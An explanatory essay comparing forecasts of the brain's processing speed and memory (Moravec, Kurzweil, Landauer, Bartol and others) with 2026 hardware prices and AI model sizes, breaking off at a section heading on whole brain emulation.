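Buttazzo took his answer about the end of Moore's law from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had already published forecasts. Both estimated the brain's processing speed and memory, and predicted that a computer with that capacity would cost about $1,000 sometime between 2020 and 2030. By the lower estimates, the processing speed has come close to that price on schedule, but the memory still costs far more.

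### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec looked for a piece of nervous tissue whose job a computer program could already do, and chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts from its output. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one reports an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image. The retina seems to process about ten such images per second, and robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection:

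10⁶ detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

Moravec put the retina's processing at 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10⁸ MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The figure for the retina is based on existing vision programs. The multiplication by 100,000 is much less secure, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec concedes that most of the brain remains mysterious and offers only his impression that its neurons work about as hard as those of the visual system.

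The result also depends on whether one scales from the retina to the brain by neuron count or by volume. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that he used the number of neurons in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and arrived at 10¹³ operations per second. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The retina has about 100 million neurons, so with the current count of 86 billion for the brain, his older method would give a factor of 860 and a total of only about 10¹² operations per second. In *Brain limits*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle makes a similar calculation but assumes 100 updates per second instead of ten, which puts the retina at 10¹⁰ operations per second. He assumes the brain is 100 to 10,000 times larger, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second.

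Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position. At chess, Deep Blue therefore matched an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, or one thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took this as support for the estimate. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a hundredth or a third would have been just as plausible, so the check rules out very few estimates of the brain's computing power.

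An estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second allows 1,000 for each of 100 billion neurons. Moravec admitted that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He was counting on very efficient programs that do the work of a thousand neurons at once without imitating each one. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, points out that the first machine of human ability could use such programs only if engineers can design them without first building a whole brain. Otherwise, that machine might have to simulate each neuron, which takes more computation.

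### One byte per synapse

Moravec assumed that the brain stores most of its information in its synapses, and that each synapse can store one byte, or 256 distinguishable states. With 10¹⁴ synapses, the brain would hold 10¹⁴ bytes, or 100 terabytes. This is one fiftieth of Buttazzo's five million gigabytes. A factor of 40 comes from the synapses, since Moravec used a tenth as many and a quarter of the bytes for each. The rest comes from the state of the neurons, for which Buttazzo raised his total by a quarter and Moravec added nothing. Buttazzo's curve for the growth of computer memory reaches 100 terabytes in 2022, not quite seven years before it reaches five million gigabytes.

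Like Buttazzo, Moravec left the wiring out of his storage estimate. Adding a 37-bit address to each one-byte weight would raise his total to about 560 terabytes. His synapse count is at the low end of the evidence, and he was guessing when he assigned one byte to each weight ("lets say one byte's worth").

Moravec observed that throughout the history of computing, machines had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, so a computer could run through its whole memory in roughly a second. Computers with less memory were limited to small programs, and those with more felt slow. His estimates for the brain, 10⁸ MIPS and 10⁸ megabytes, have the same ratio. He took this as further evidence that both figures were about right, although each could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

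### The price of a brain

The largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to exceed the brain's computing power within a decade. He thought nobody would use them to imitate a person, because they cost tens of millions of dollars, physicists needed them, and hiring a person cost much less. In his view, humanlike machines would make economic sense only when the computers that served as their brains cost about $1,000. He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

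By Moravec's figures, a $1,000 computer did 1 MIPS in 1990 and had to double in speed 26.6 times to match the brain. Doubling every 18 months, the pace he gave for the 1980s, would take 40 years and end in 2030. Doubling every year, the pace he saw in the late 1990s, would have taken until 2016, and doubling every two years, the pace of the decades after the war, would take until 2043. His date was therefore fairly cautious by the standards of 1998, when he thought growth might speed up further.

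Moravec's earlier forecasts were much less cautious. In 1974 he put the brain at 10¹² operations per second and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that speed in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. His 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* again gave ten years for closing what was then a millionfold gap. *Mind Children* put the requirement at 10¹³ operations per second and projected a $10,000 machine that could meet it by about 2020 or 2030. Between 1974 and 1998 his estimate of the brain grew a hundredfold and his price limit fell from billions of dollars to $1,000, which accounts for most of the delay in his projected dates. Hardware kept pace with his predictions. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than 10¹³ operations per second.

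### Kurzweil's estimates of 1999, 2005 and 2024

Kurzweil's 1999 calculation starts from connections. He took 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and let every connection perform 200 calculations per second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

In 1997, $2,000 worth of neural-network chips could perform about 2 billion connection calculations per second. Kurzweil assumed that this speed would double every year, which gives 23 doublings and 1.7 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2020. He expected a $1,000 general-purpose personal computer to reach that level by 2025. He put the brain's memory at 10¹⁵ bits, or ten bits per synapse, which is 125 terabytes and close to Moravec's figure. A billion bits of RAM cost about $200 in 1998. Assuming that the amount of memory a dollar buys would double every 18 months, he expected 10¹⁵ bits to cost $1,000 by 2023, although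 his inputs give 2024.

In 2005 he separated what a machine needs to do the brain's work from what it needs to copy a particular person. For the first, Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, collected estimates from models of brain regions:

- From Moravec's retina he derived 10¹⁴ calculations per second. He compared the brain with 0.02 grams of image-processing neurons, which makes it 75,000 times as heavy.
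- Lloyd Watts, who built working models of the auditory system, needed 10¹¹ calculations per second to locate sounds as well as people do. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which again gives about 10¹⁴.
- A simulation of 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum at the University of Texas needed 10⁸ calculations per second. At the same rate per neuron, the whole brain comes to 10¹⁵.

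Kurzweil raised these estimates to 10¹⁶ calculations per second to be conservative. He thought that copying a person's knowledge and personality might require modeling the parts of individual neurons, which would take about 1,000 calculations per synaptic event, or 10¹⁹ per second in total.

The two memory figures of 2005 are even further apart. Kurzweil based the lower one on how much a person knows, not on synapses. Studies of expertise suggest that a person masters about 100,000 "chunks" of knowledge in a field. A chess master knows about that many positions, and Shakespeare used words in nearly that many meanings. Kurzweil assumed that professional knowledge is 1% of everything a person knows, which makes 10⁷ chunks. He allowed a million bits for each, based on his work on pattern recognition, and got 10¹³ bits, or 1.25 terabytes. Both the 1% and the million bits are guesses, and if either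 is off by a factor of ten, so is the total. For the higher figure, he allowed 10,000 bits per connection to record its wiring and chemistry, and got 10¹⁸ bits, or 125 petabytes. Buttazzo's 5 PB is 4,000 times the lower figure and a twenty-fifth of the higher one.

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹³ bits of memory by about 2018 and an ordinary personal computer to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2025. He brought the date for brain-equivalent hardware forward to around 2020 by counting on specialised chips and the idle capacity of other people's computers on the internet, which he thought could improve price-performance by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Borrowing idle capacity works only while few people do it, since the gain disappears when every owner tries it.

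In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil still expects a computer to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which it has to converse like a person, by 2029. He also still places the Singularity, the merging of human and machine intelligence, around 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he reached the 2045 date by extrapolating computing power and guessing how much of it would transform society. The main change in the sequel is that he lowered his estimate for the brain from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

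In a 2020 review, four years before that book, the research funder Open Philanthropy consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation. It concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude around that figure. Moravec's estimate and both of Kurzweil's figures for matching the brain's function are within a factor of about ten of 10¹⁵.

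### What a thousand dollars buys in 2026

Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, after inflation. That is 13.5 doublings in 18 years, or one every 16 months, which is slower than he had forecast. In 2005 he estimated that a thousandfold gain would take about eight years, but at one doubling every 16 months it takes more than thirteen. The essay *Halfway to the Singularity* notes that by his own data $1,000 bought a hundred times less in 2023 than the 10¹⁶ operations per second he had projected. A version of his chart shown in a talk ends at 65 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 6.5 × 10¹³ for $1,000. At one doubling every 16 months from 2023, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2024 and 10¹⁶ in about 2033. Lowering the estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold therefore made the projected date about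 nine years earlier.

The result is similar for a single product, Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080 graphics card, which went on sale in January 2025 for $999. It performs about 5.6 × 10¹³ operations per second on 32-bit numbers, a little over half of Moravec's requirement. Nvidia advertises about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on the 4-bit numbers that some AI models use, which is well above the requirement. An operation on a graphics card is not quite the same as an instruction on a 1998 processor, but Moravec's forecast was still a good one, since it came this close from 28 years ahead.

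The forecasts for memory were much less accurate. In September 2026, the contract price of a 2 GiB (2.15-gigabyte) chip was $48, so $1,000 bought about 45 gigabytes. The table shows the cost of enough chips to match each estimate of the brain's memory, excluding the rest of the computer.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Memory | Date given for about $1,000 | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
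| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 100 TB | before 2030 | $2.2 million |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 125 TB | speed 2020, memory 2023 | $2.8 million |
| Kurzweil, 2005, the brain's function | 10¹⁶ | 1.25 TB | speed 2020, memory 2018 | $28,000 |
| Kurzweil, 2005, each connection | 10¹⁹ | 125 PB | none | $2.8 billion |

The current shortage explains only part of the gap. In October 2025, before most of the price rise, $1,000 bought about 250 gigabytes, which is 1/400 of Moravec's figure and a fifth of Kurzweil's smallest. Measured from Kurzweil's price for 1998, the amount $1,000 buys had doubled every 3.2 years instead of every 18 months. At that pace, $1,000 would buy 100 terabytes in the early 2050s.

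Moravec's constant ratio of memory to speed has therefore broken down. By his rule, the RTX 5080 graphics card, at 5.6 × 10⁷ MIPS, should have 56 terabytes of memory, but it has 16 gigabytes. It could process everything in its memory in less than a third of a millisecond if the memory could deliver data that fast. Speed outgrew memory because engineers put thousands of processors side by side on a chip, while memory cells became hard to shrink. Such a card suits programs that use each stored number many times. It is poorly suited to simulating a brain, which requires storing an enormous number of synapses and using each only a few times per second.

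### Why a parameter is not a synapse

Artificial neural networks reuse their numbers heavily, and the largest have grown towards the scale of these estimates. Their size is usually given in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, nearly all of which are weights. Mistral Large 4, a 2026 model from the French company Mistral AI, has about 1.05 trillion parameters, and Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the size of their best models. If a parameter were equivalent to a synapse, Mistral Large 4 would have about 1% as many synapses as a brain with 10¹⁴, and a smaller share if the brain's true total is a few times higher.

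A parameter and a synapse both set the strength of a connection, but one parameter can do the work of a great many synapses because a computer, unlike a brain, can apply the same weight in many places. Moravec's retina is an example. A program that finds edges with a 5 × 5 grid of weights stores 25 numbers and applies them at each of a million points in the image. The retina has to grow the same circuit a million times, which takes 25 million synapses even if one synapse can do the work of one weight. Language models also reuse their weights, applying the same ones to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text.

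Other differences also mean that it takes more than one parameter to represent a synapse. A synapse has a delay and a position on the receiving neuron, and plasticity keeps changing its strength, whereas a parameter normally stays fixed after training. The brain's wiring is also information that must be stored, while the designers of an artificial network usually fix the wiring in advance. Kurzweil allowed 10,000 bits per connection for such details. Companies commonly store a parameter in 8 or 16 bits.

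Parameters and synapses also differ in how often they are active. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parts. Kimi K2, for example, uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for any one token. A synapse transmits when its neuron fires, whatever the task.

Nobody has a general rate for converting parameters to synapses, and it probably differs from task to task. Models of about a trillion parameters write computer code and answer questions in dozens of languages, which nobody would expect from 1% of a human brain. But they do not have to control a body or keep learning from a day's experience, as a brain does. Stored at one byte per parameter, Mistral Large 4 takes 1.05 terabytes, close to the 1.25 terabytes Kurzweil proposed for everything a person knows. This is probably a coincidence, given how he arrived at that figure.

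### Hardware without the right software

The usual objection to both forecasts is that a fast computer with a large memory does nothing until somebody writes the program. Moravec knew this objection from his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who held that the computers of the 1970s were already sufficient. McCarthy joked that the missing theory would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

Moravec replied with a history of the computers used in AI research. From 1960 to 1990 computing power in general grew 100,000-fold, but the machines that AI researchers could afford stayed at about 1 MIPS, because their budgets shrank as computers became cheaper. On his scale, 1 MIPS barely matches an insect's brain. Once their computers began to double in power every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, programs started to read print, recognise speech and drive on roads. He concluded that AI improves as fast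 as its researchers' hardware does. His explanation was that at 1 MIPS programmers had to write every step by hand, while at 100 MIPS a program could weigh many hypotheses and adjust its own parameters from examples, and that with more power learning would replace programming.

This reply has aged well. Language models learn from examples on a scale that no programmer could match by hand. Moravec even described a similar arrangement, in which large computers "at the factory" would do the training and customers would receive copies of the result. But while his history shows that progress depended on faster hardware, it doesn't show that faster hardware is enough to produce intelligence. Faster computers let people try more ideas, but people still had to find the ones that worked.

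Kurzweil conceded more to the objection. He expected the software about a decade after the hardware and proposed to get it by studying the brain. He argued that this was feasible because the brain's design is compact. The human genome contains 800 million bytes, but he estimated that only 30 to 100 million remain once repetition is removed, which is less than the code of Microsoft Word. The genome contains the wiring pattern of the cerebellum once, and growth repeats it billions of times. The other details of an adult brain come from experience, which a machine could acquire for itself.

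But a short recipe can be very hard to discover, and the genome works only in a living cell that already has the machinery to carry it out. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil confuses the collection of biological data, which may grow exponentially, with insight, which grows much more slowly. AI researchers borrowed the idea of weighted connections from neuroscience decades ago, but they have built the most capable systems so far mostly through mathematics, experiment and very large amounts of text, rather than by the route Kurzweil proposed.

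Supercomputers test whether brain-equivalent hardware is enough to produce human intelligence. Kurzweil noted in 2005 that IBM's Blue Gene/L would perform 3.6 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second with about 100 terabytes of main storage. The machine exceeded Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, equalled his estimate of its memory, and had 80 times the memory Kurzweil thought necessary for the brain's function. The K computer reached 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2011. Neither machine produced anything like human intelligence. Moravec could fairly answer that nobody had tried, since both were used for scientific calculations, as he had predicted.

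AI companies have since tried, with far more computing than Moravec thought a brain uses. At his estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second, a thirty-year-old's brain has performed about 10²³ operations. Public estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 200 times as many. At Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ per second, the ratio would be only two. GPT-4 could pass a bar examination but failed at some puzzles that most adults solve easily. Either the brain performs many more operations than Moravec estimated, or it learns much more from each one, and hardware estimates alone are not enough to determine which.

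## Landauer and Bartol: measuring how much information a brain holds

Buttazzo's four bytes per synapse came from a standard number format, and Moravec's one byte was a guess. Other researchers have tried to measure how much information a brain holds. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that an adult remembers about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, found that a synapse in a rat's brain can store about 4.7 bits, which comes to 59 terabytes for a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses. That is 470,000 times Landauer's figure. Both could be right, because Landauer measured what people can show they remember, while Bartol's group measured how much synapses can store.

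### Two bits per second

Thomas Landauer worked at Bell Communications Research, which was closely tied to Bell Labs. Claude Shannon had founded information theory at Bell Labs to analyse telephone lines. The theory measures information in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Merkle (1988) explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* that Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future, and compared what went in with what came out.

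Landauer analysed experiments, some of them his own, in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. The experimenters tested them minutes to days later, often with true/false or multiple-choice questions, because even a vague memory helps a person pick the right answer. Since anyone can get some answers right by guessing, many of the experiments also tested people who had never come across the material. The difference between the two groups' scores shows how much the first group remembered.

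Information theory converts such scores into bits. A true/false question can reveal at most one bit. Someone who gets 90% of a long series right has shown about 0.53 bits per question, and someone who gets 50% right has shown none. Landauer divided the bits people remembered by the time they had spent on the material, and got close to two bits per second for every kind of material.

A person who is awake for 16 hours a day over 70 years has about 1.5 × 10⁹ waking seconds, which gives

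1.5 × 10⁹ seconds × 2 bits per second ≈ 3 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 370 megabytes

This assumes that nothing is lost after the test, so Landauer also used measured rates of loss from very long-term memory. A simple model shows how much forgetting matters. If people learn r bits a year and lose a fraction λ of what they know each year, then after t years they know

M = (r / λ) · (1 − e^(−λt))

Two bits per waking second is about 4.2 × 10⁷ bits a year. At age 70, a person would retain 1.1 × 10⁹ bits if half of what they knew faded every 20 years, or 3 × 10⁸ bits if half faded every five years. These half-lives are only examples, but even the shorter one lowers the total by no more than a factor of ten.

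Landauer also estimated how much information adults need to perform as they do. His different methods all gave estimates of around 10⁹ bits. This agreement is encouraging, but the result still depends on a judgment about how many bits an item of knowledge contains. Kurzweil's lower estimate of 2005, which also started from what people know, is 10,000 times higher because he allowed a million bits per chunk of knowledge, whereas Landauer's total would allow only 100 bits for each of Kurzweil's chunks.

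People can take in information faster than two bits per second for short periods. *An introduction to memory competitions, records and techniques* (2025) converts contest results into bits per second based on how much storage a computer would need for the same material. A shuffled pack of 52 cards contains log₂(52!), or about 226 bits, so a competitor who memorises one in 20 seconds takes in 11 bits per second. But these are trained people working at full effort, often for a minute or less. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) puts human behaviour at a similar rate, about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, makes ten keystrokes per second, and English is so predictable that each one carries only about one bit. Even a person who permanently stored 10 bits every waking second would have less than 2 gigabytes after 70 years.

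### Merkle's case for the small figure

Merkle trusted Landauer's figure more than estimates based on the brain's hardware. The mathematician John von Neumann had estimated 10²⁰ bits by counting all the nerve impulses in a lifetime, which Merkle considered almost certainly too high. Others had multiplied the number of synapses by a few bits each. Merkle objected that the brain is highly redundant, and that a large number of synapses does not prove that all of them add to its memory.

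He considered Landauer's figure accurate only to within a factor of ten, and noted that it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle and whatever a person is holding in mind. He still concluded that a machine with human abilities might need little more hardware than existed in 1988, if only people knew how to organise it.

This conclusion goes further than Landauer's data. His subjects could already see, hear and understand language, and the tests measured only the information people had added to those abilities. A machine would have to store the abilities too. Personal computers passed 125 megabytes of memory in the late 1990s, and nobody has since found a way to fit human abilities into that space. Mistral Large 4, at one byte per parameter, takes up more than 8,000 times as much. Its designers may be using storage wastefully, but they have had strong financial reasons to make such models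 smaller.

### Pairs of synapses with a shared history

How much information a synapse can store depends on how precisely the brain sets its strength. If strengths drifted at random by half their value, only a few levels could be told apart. Bartol, at the Salk Institute in California, and his colleagues found a way to measure this precision without stimulating any neurons.

An axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, sometimes forms two synapses on the same dendrite, a branch where another neuron receives input. Both synapses receive the same pulses and are exposed to the same activity in the receiving neuron. If experience sets a synapse's strength, the two should end up equally strong, and any difference between them shows how imprecise that process is.

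Bartol and colleagues measured the size of synapses instead of their strength, because the two are closely related. Synapses on dendritic spines with larger heads have more receptors and respond more reliably. They used electron microscope images of thin slices to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. The block measured 6 × 6 × 5 micrometres and contained 449 synapses, including 287 on spines that lay entirely inside it. The block yielded ten usable pairs, and tissue from two other rats added seven.

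For each pair, they calculated the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean. The median was 0.083, so the two heads in a typical pair differed by about 12% of their average volume. Small spines matched as closely as large ones. Synapses from the same axon on different dendrites had a CV of 0.39 and were no more alike than random pairs, so the match depends on both neurons.

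Spine heads varied in volume by a factor of 60, and the number of distinguishable sizes is the number of steps that fit into this range. The researchers let neighbouring sizes overlap so that an ideal observer would assign a spine to the right one 69% of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception. The number of sizes is then

N = log(60) / log(1 + 2 · CV · z)

where z is 1.015 for the 69% threshold. With a CV of 0.083, each size is about 17% larger than the one below it, and N is 26.3. The base-2 logarithm of 26.3 is 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits.

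Seventeen random pairs from the block would match as closely as these only about once in 5,000 tries, so the match is very unlikely to be chance. The exact CV is much less certain because seventeen pairs is a small sample. The researchers also left out a group of three neighbouring synapses formed by a single swelling of an axon, one larger than the other two, although they report that including it would make little difference. Errors in measuring the spines could make the brain look less precise than it is, so they regard 26 sizes as a minimum for this tissue, but they examined only one part of the hippocampus, in three rats.

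It also takes many pulses to read the 4.7 bits, because a synapse often fails to respond to a pulse and a single response reveals little about its strength. The same randomness should make it hard for the brain to set strengths so precisely. Bartol and colleagues suggest that each synapse averages its activity over time. If a synapse responds to a fraction p of pulses, reaching a given CV takes (1 − p) / (p · CV²) pulses. A synapse that responds to one pulse in ten needs about 1,300 pulses, or 22 minutes at one pulse per second. At the same rate, one that responds to half of them needs less than two and a half minutes.

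### Re-estimates from 2023 to 2026

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the same block of tissue with a different method. The 2015 formula assumes that sizes fill the whole range evenly, so one unusually large spine can greatly change the result. When the researchers added the largest spine known from that part of the hippocampus, the 2015 formula gave 39 sizes instead of 26.

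The new method sorts all measured spines by volume and groups them into bins. Starting from the smallest spine, it puts every spine within the median CV of the pairs into the same bin, then starts a new bin with the next largest spine. The median CV was 0.12 when calculated from only the ten pairs from the block, and 288 spines filled 24 bins, with a standard error of 5.4. Adding the very large spine raised the number of bins only to 25.

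If spines were spread evenly over the 24 bins, each synapse could store log₂ 24, or 4.59 bits. Some bins are fuller than others, which makes a spine's size easier to guess in advance. Shannon's formula takes this into account:

H = Σ p · log₂(1/p)

where p is the fraction of spines in each bin. The result is 4.1 bits, equivalent to about 17 sizes used equally often.

Both analyses use the same tissue, so their agreement does not independently confirm the 2015 figure. It does show that the number of bits is much more stable than the number of sizes. With a CV of 0.12, the 2015 formula would give only 19 sizes, but this lowers the estimate by just half a bit.

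Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, took a more independent approach. They collected published spine measurements from several mammals, including humans, and calculated how much information the spread of sizes could carry. They based the smallest meaningful difference in size on random fluctuations in a spine's molecules rather than on pairs of spines. They found 1.9 to 3.4 bits in a spine's volume or surface area. Their figure for rat hippocampus was 2.7 to 2.8 bits, about two bits below Bartol's 4.7, because they chose a different source of noise.

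Capacity also varies within a single brain. In *Regional and LTP-Dependent Variation of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity in Rat Hippocampus*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2022) found differences between regions of the hippocampus. *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* reports that capacity increases after long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses that experimenters produce with bursts of stimulation. Using one figure for every synapse in the human brain is therefore a rough approximation, especially for the cerebellum and other regions that these studies barely cover.

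Recent theoretical work questions whether bits per synapse can simply be added up. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities*, a 2025 conference paper revised in April 2026, analyses Hopfield networks, which store patterns and can complete them from a fragment. It calculates how much information single connections, pairs and larger groups carry about the stored patterns. Some of this information is synergistic, meaning that a group of connections carries more than the sum of what each carries alone. Measuring synapses one at a time can therefore miss part of what a network has stored, though the theory covers only mathematical networks and gives no new figure for the brain.

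### From one synapse to a whole brain

The table converts these results into totals for the two ends of the range of synapse counts.

| What the estimate counts | Bits per synapse | At 10¹⁴ synapses | At 10¹⁵ synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person remembers (Landauer) | – | 0.000125 TB | 0.000125 TB |
| Spine volume or area (Karbowski and Urban) | 1.9 to 3.4 | 24 to 43 TB | 240 to 430 TB |
| Spine head volume (Samavat and colleagues) | 4.1 | 51 TB | 510 TB |
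| Spine head volume (Bartol and colleagues) | 4.7 | 59 TB | 590 TB |
| Buttazzo's 32-bit weight | 32 | 400 TB | 4,000 TB |
| 5-bit weight and 37-bit target address | 42 | 525 TB | 5,250 TB |
| 32-bit weight and 37-bit target address | 69 | 860 TB | 8,600 TB |

The best-known total, "at least a petabyte", is higher than any of the measured ones. It comes from Bartol's co-author Terrence Sejnowski, quoted in the Salk Institute's press release about their study, *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought* (2016). At 4.7 bits per synapse, a petabyte would take 1.7 × 10¹⁵ synapses, more than even the popular figure of 10¹⁵. A petabit, one eighth as much, would take only 2.1 × 10¹⁴, which is close to the best estimates of the number of synapses in the brain, so someone may have confused bits with bytes.

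The tenfold increase in the headline is also doubtful. Bartol said that his group had found ten times as many sizes as people had assumed, but capacity depends on the logarithm of the number of sizes. According to the release, people had assumed one or two bits, so 4.7 bits is 2.4 to 4.7 times as much.

Bartol's figure would have changed Buttazzo's forecast only slightly. Storing each weight in 4.7 bits instead of 32 reduces the storage for the weights of his 10¹⁵ synapses from 4 PB to 0.59 PB, which brings his date forward by about 3.3 years. If the total also includes each synapse's target address, the date moves by less than one year, because a less precise weight does not shorten the address.

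### Why capacity exceeds memory

At 10¹⁴ synapses, Landauer's total is one remembered bit for every 100,000 synapses. Redundancy partly explains this low ratio. Bartol's method depends on redundant synapses, since two that are always the same size store only one value between them. According to an estimate in the press release, such doubling occurs about 10% of the time in the hippocampus.

The brain may need this duplication because synapses do not last. In rodents, up to 15% of spines in sensory cortex and 5% in motor cortex turn over each day, according to figures quoted in *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference*. *Formation and Maintenance of Robust Long-Term Information Storage* (Fauth, Wörgötter and Tetzlaff, 2015) models connections made of several synapses each, and finds that a connection can preserve information for months while its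 synapses form and disappear. But a few synapses per connection account for only a small part of a factor of 100,000.

New learning also overwrites old memories. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* analyses synapses that can take only a limited number of strengths. In a large group of synapses with just two possible strengths, the information stored grows only with the square root of their number, so a hundred times as many synapses store ten times as much. Nobody knows how closely real neurons follow this rule, but it shows that a network's usable memory can be far less than the combined capacity of its synapses.

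Landauer's tests also missed much of what synapses store. Recognising a face, catching a ball and using the grammar of one's native language all depend on learned connections, but asking people which pictures they saw yesterday doesn't measure these abilities. If Landauer's total were a hundred times too low for this reason, the corrected total would still be 4,700 times smaller than Bartol's for 10¹⁴ synapses. Landauer himself expected the brain to have far more capacity than it needs to store facts, and speculated that this is why people can retrieve them so flexibly and creatively.

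### What synapse size leaves out

The size of the spine head may reflect only part of the information a synapse stores. In Bartol's pairs, the spine necks, which join the heads to the dendrite, also had closely matching diameters. Neck diameter was largely unrelated to head volume, so it could carry additional information. Samavat and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because biochemical and other structural changes could add to it.

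A synapse's location also carries information. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* counts the possible targets of a new synapse in the same way as its possible strengths. A choice among 10,000 targets carries up to log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, nearly three times the 4.7 bits carried by a synapse's size. The paper points out that an ideal observer could read this much by inspecting the synapse directly. A working network may be able to store and retrieve much less.

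Some memory may be stored outside synapses. For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, about 8% of those they invited. Of these, 70.5% agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, but participants did not agree on which physical details matter. Other candidates include chemical changes inside the cell, the ion channels that determine how easily a neuron fires, and the insulation around axons. Some of these may hold copies of the same information. *What are memories made of?* also mentions that spines on hippocampal neurons disappear in the cold and return in the same places on rewarming, and that patients keep their long-term memories through operations in which surgeons cool the body deeply and stop the circulation. If human spines behave the same way, something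 else must preserve the information while they are gone.

### What a simulation has to keep

Landauer's and Bartol's totals don't measure how much memory a brain simulation needs. A simulation that reproduces a brain's activity has to store every connection it simulates, including the redundant ones, because nobody yet knows which ones it could do without. It also has to store the address of each connection's target, which in a brain is set by the physical path of the axon. For a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, the weights and addresses together take 525 terabytes, even with 5-bit weights. That is more than four million times Landauer's 125 megabytes, and the simulation would need it even if the person it copied could recall no more than Landauer estimated.

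Five bits may also be too few if the simulation has to learn. Bartol's sizes are about 17% apart, so a program that stored only the nearest size would round away a 1% change, and a long series of such changes would have no effect. The program could round up or down at random, so that small changes add up correctly on average, or it could store more precise weights.

Real synapses seem to keep a separate record of recent activity. Bartol and colleagues suggest that the enzyme CaMKII averages this activity, since it integrates calcium signals in the spine over minutes to hours. A program that imitates this needs at least one more variable for each synapse. At 32 bits per synapse, that variable alone would take up 400 terabytes for 10¹⁴ synapses, almost seven times as much as the strengths that Bartol's group measured.

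## Sandberg and Bostrom: storage at each level of biological detail

Besides synaptic strengths and a record of recent activity, a brain simulation might have to store the voltage at different places along each neuron's branches and the changing concentrations of thousands of kinds of molecules inside it. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated the memory needed at each level of detail, from averaged groups of neurons down to single molecules. By their figures, giving every neuron electrically active branches adds only a quarter to the storage of a simple spiking network, while adding the cell's chemistry multiplies that storage by a hundred or more.

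The report grew out of a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, held in May 2007 for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. It covers whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish this from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The language model would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out. An emulation of the writer's brain would either remember the event or report that it could not.

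### Eleven levels of detail

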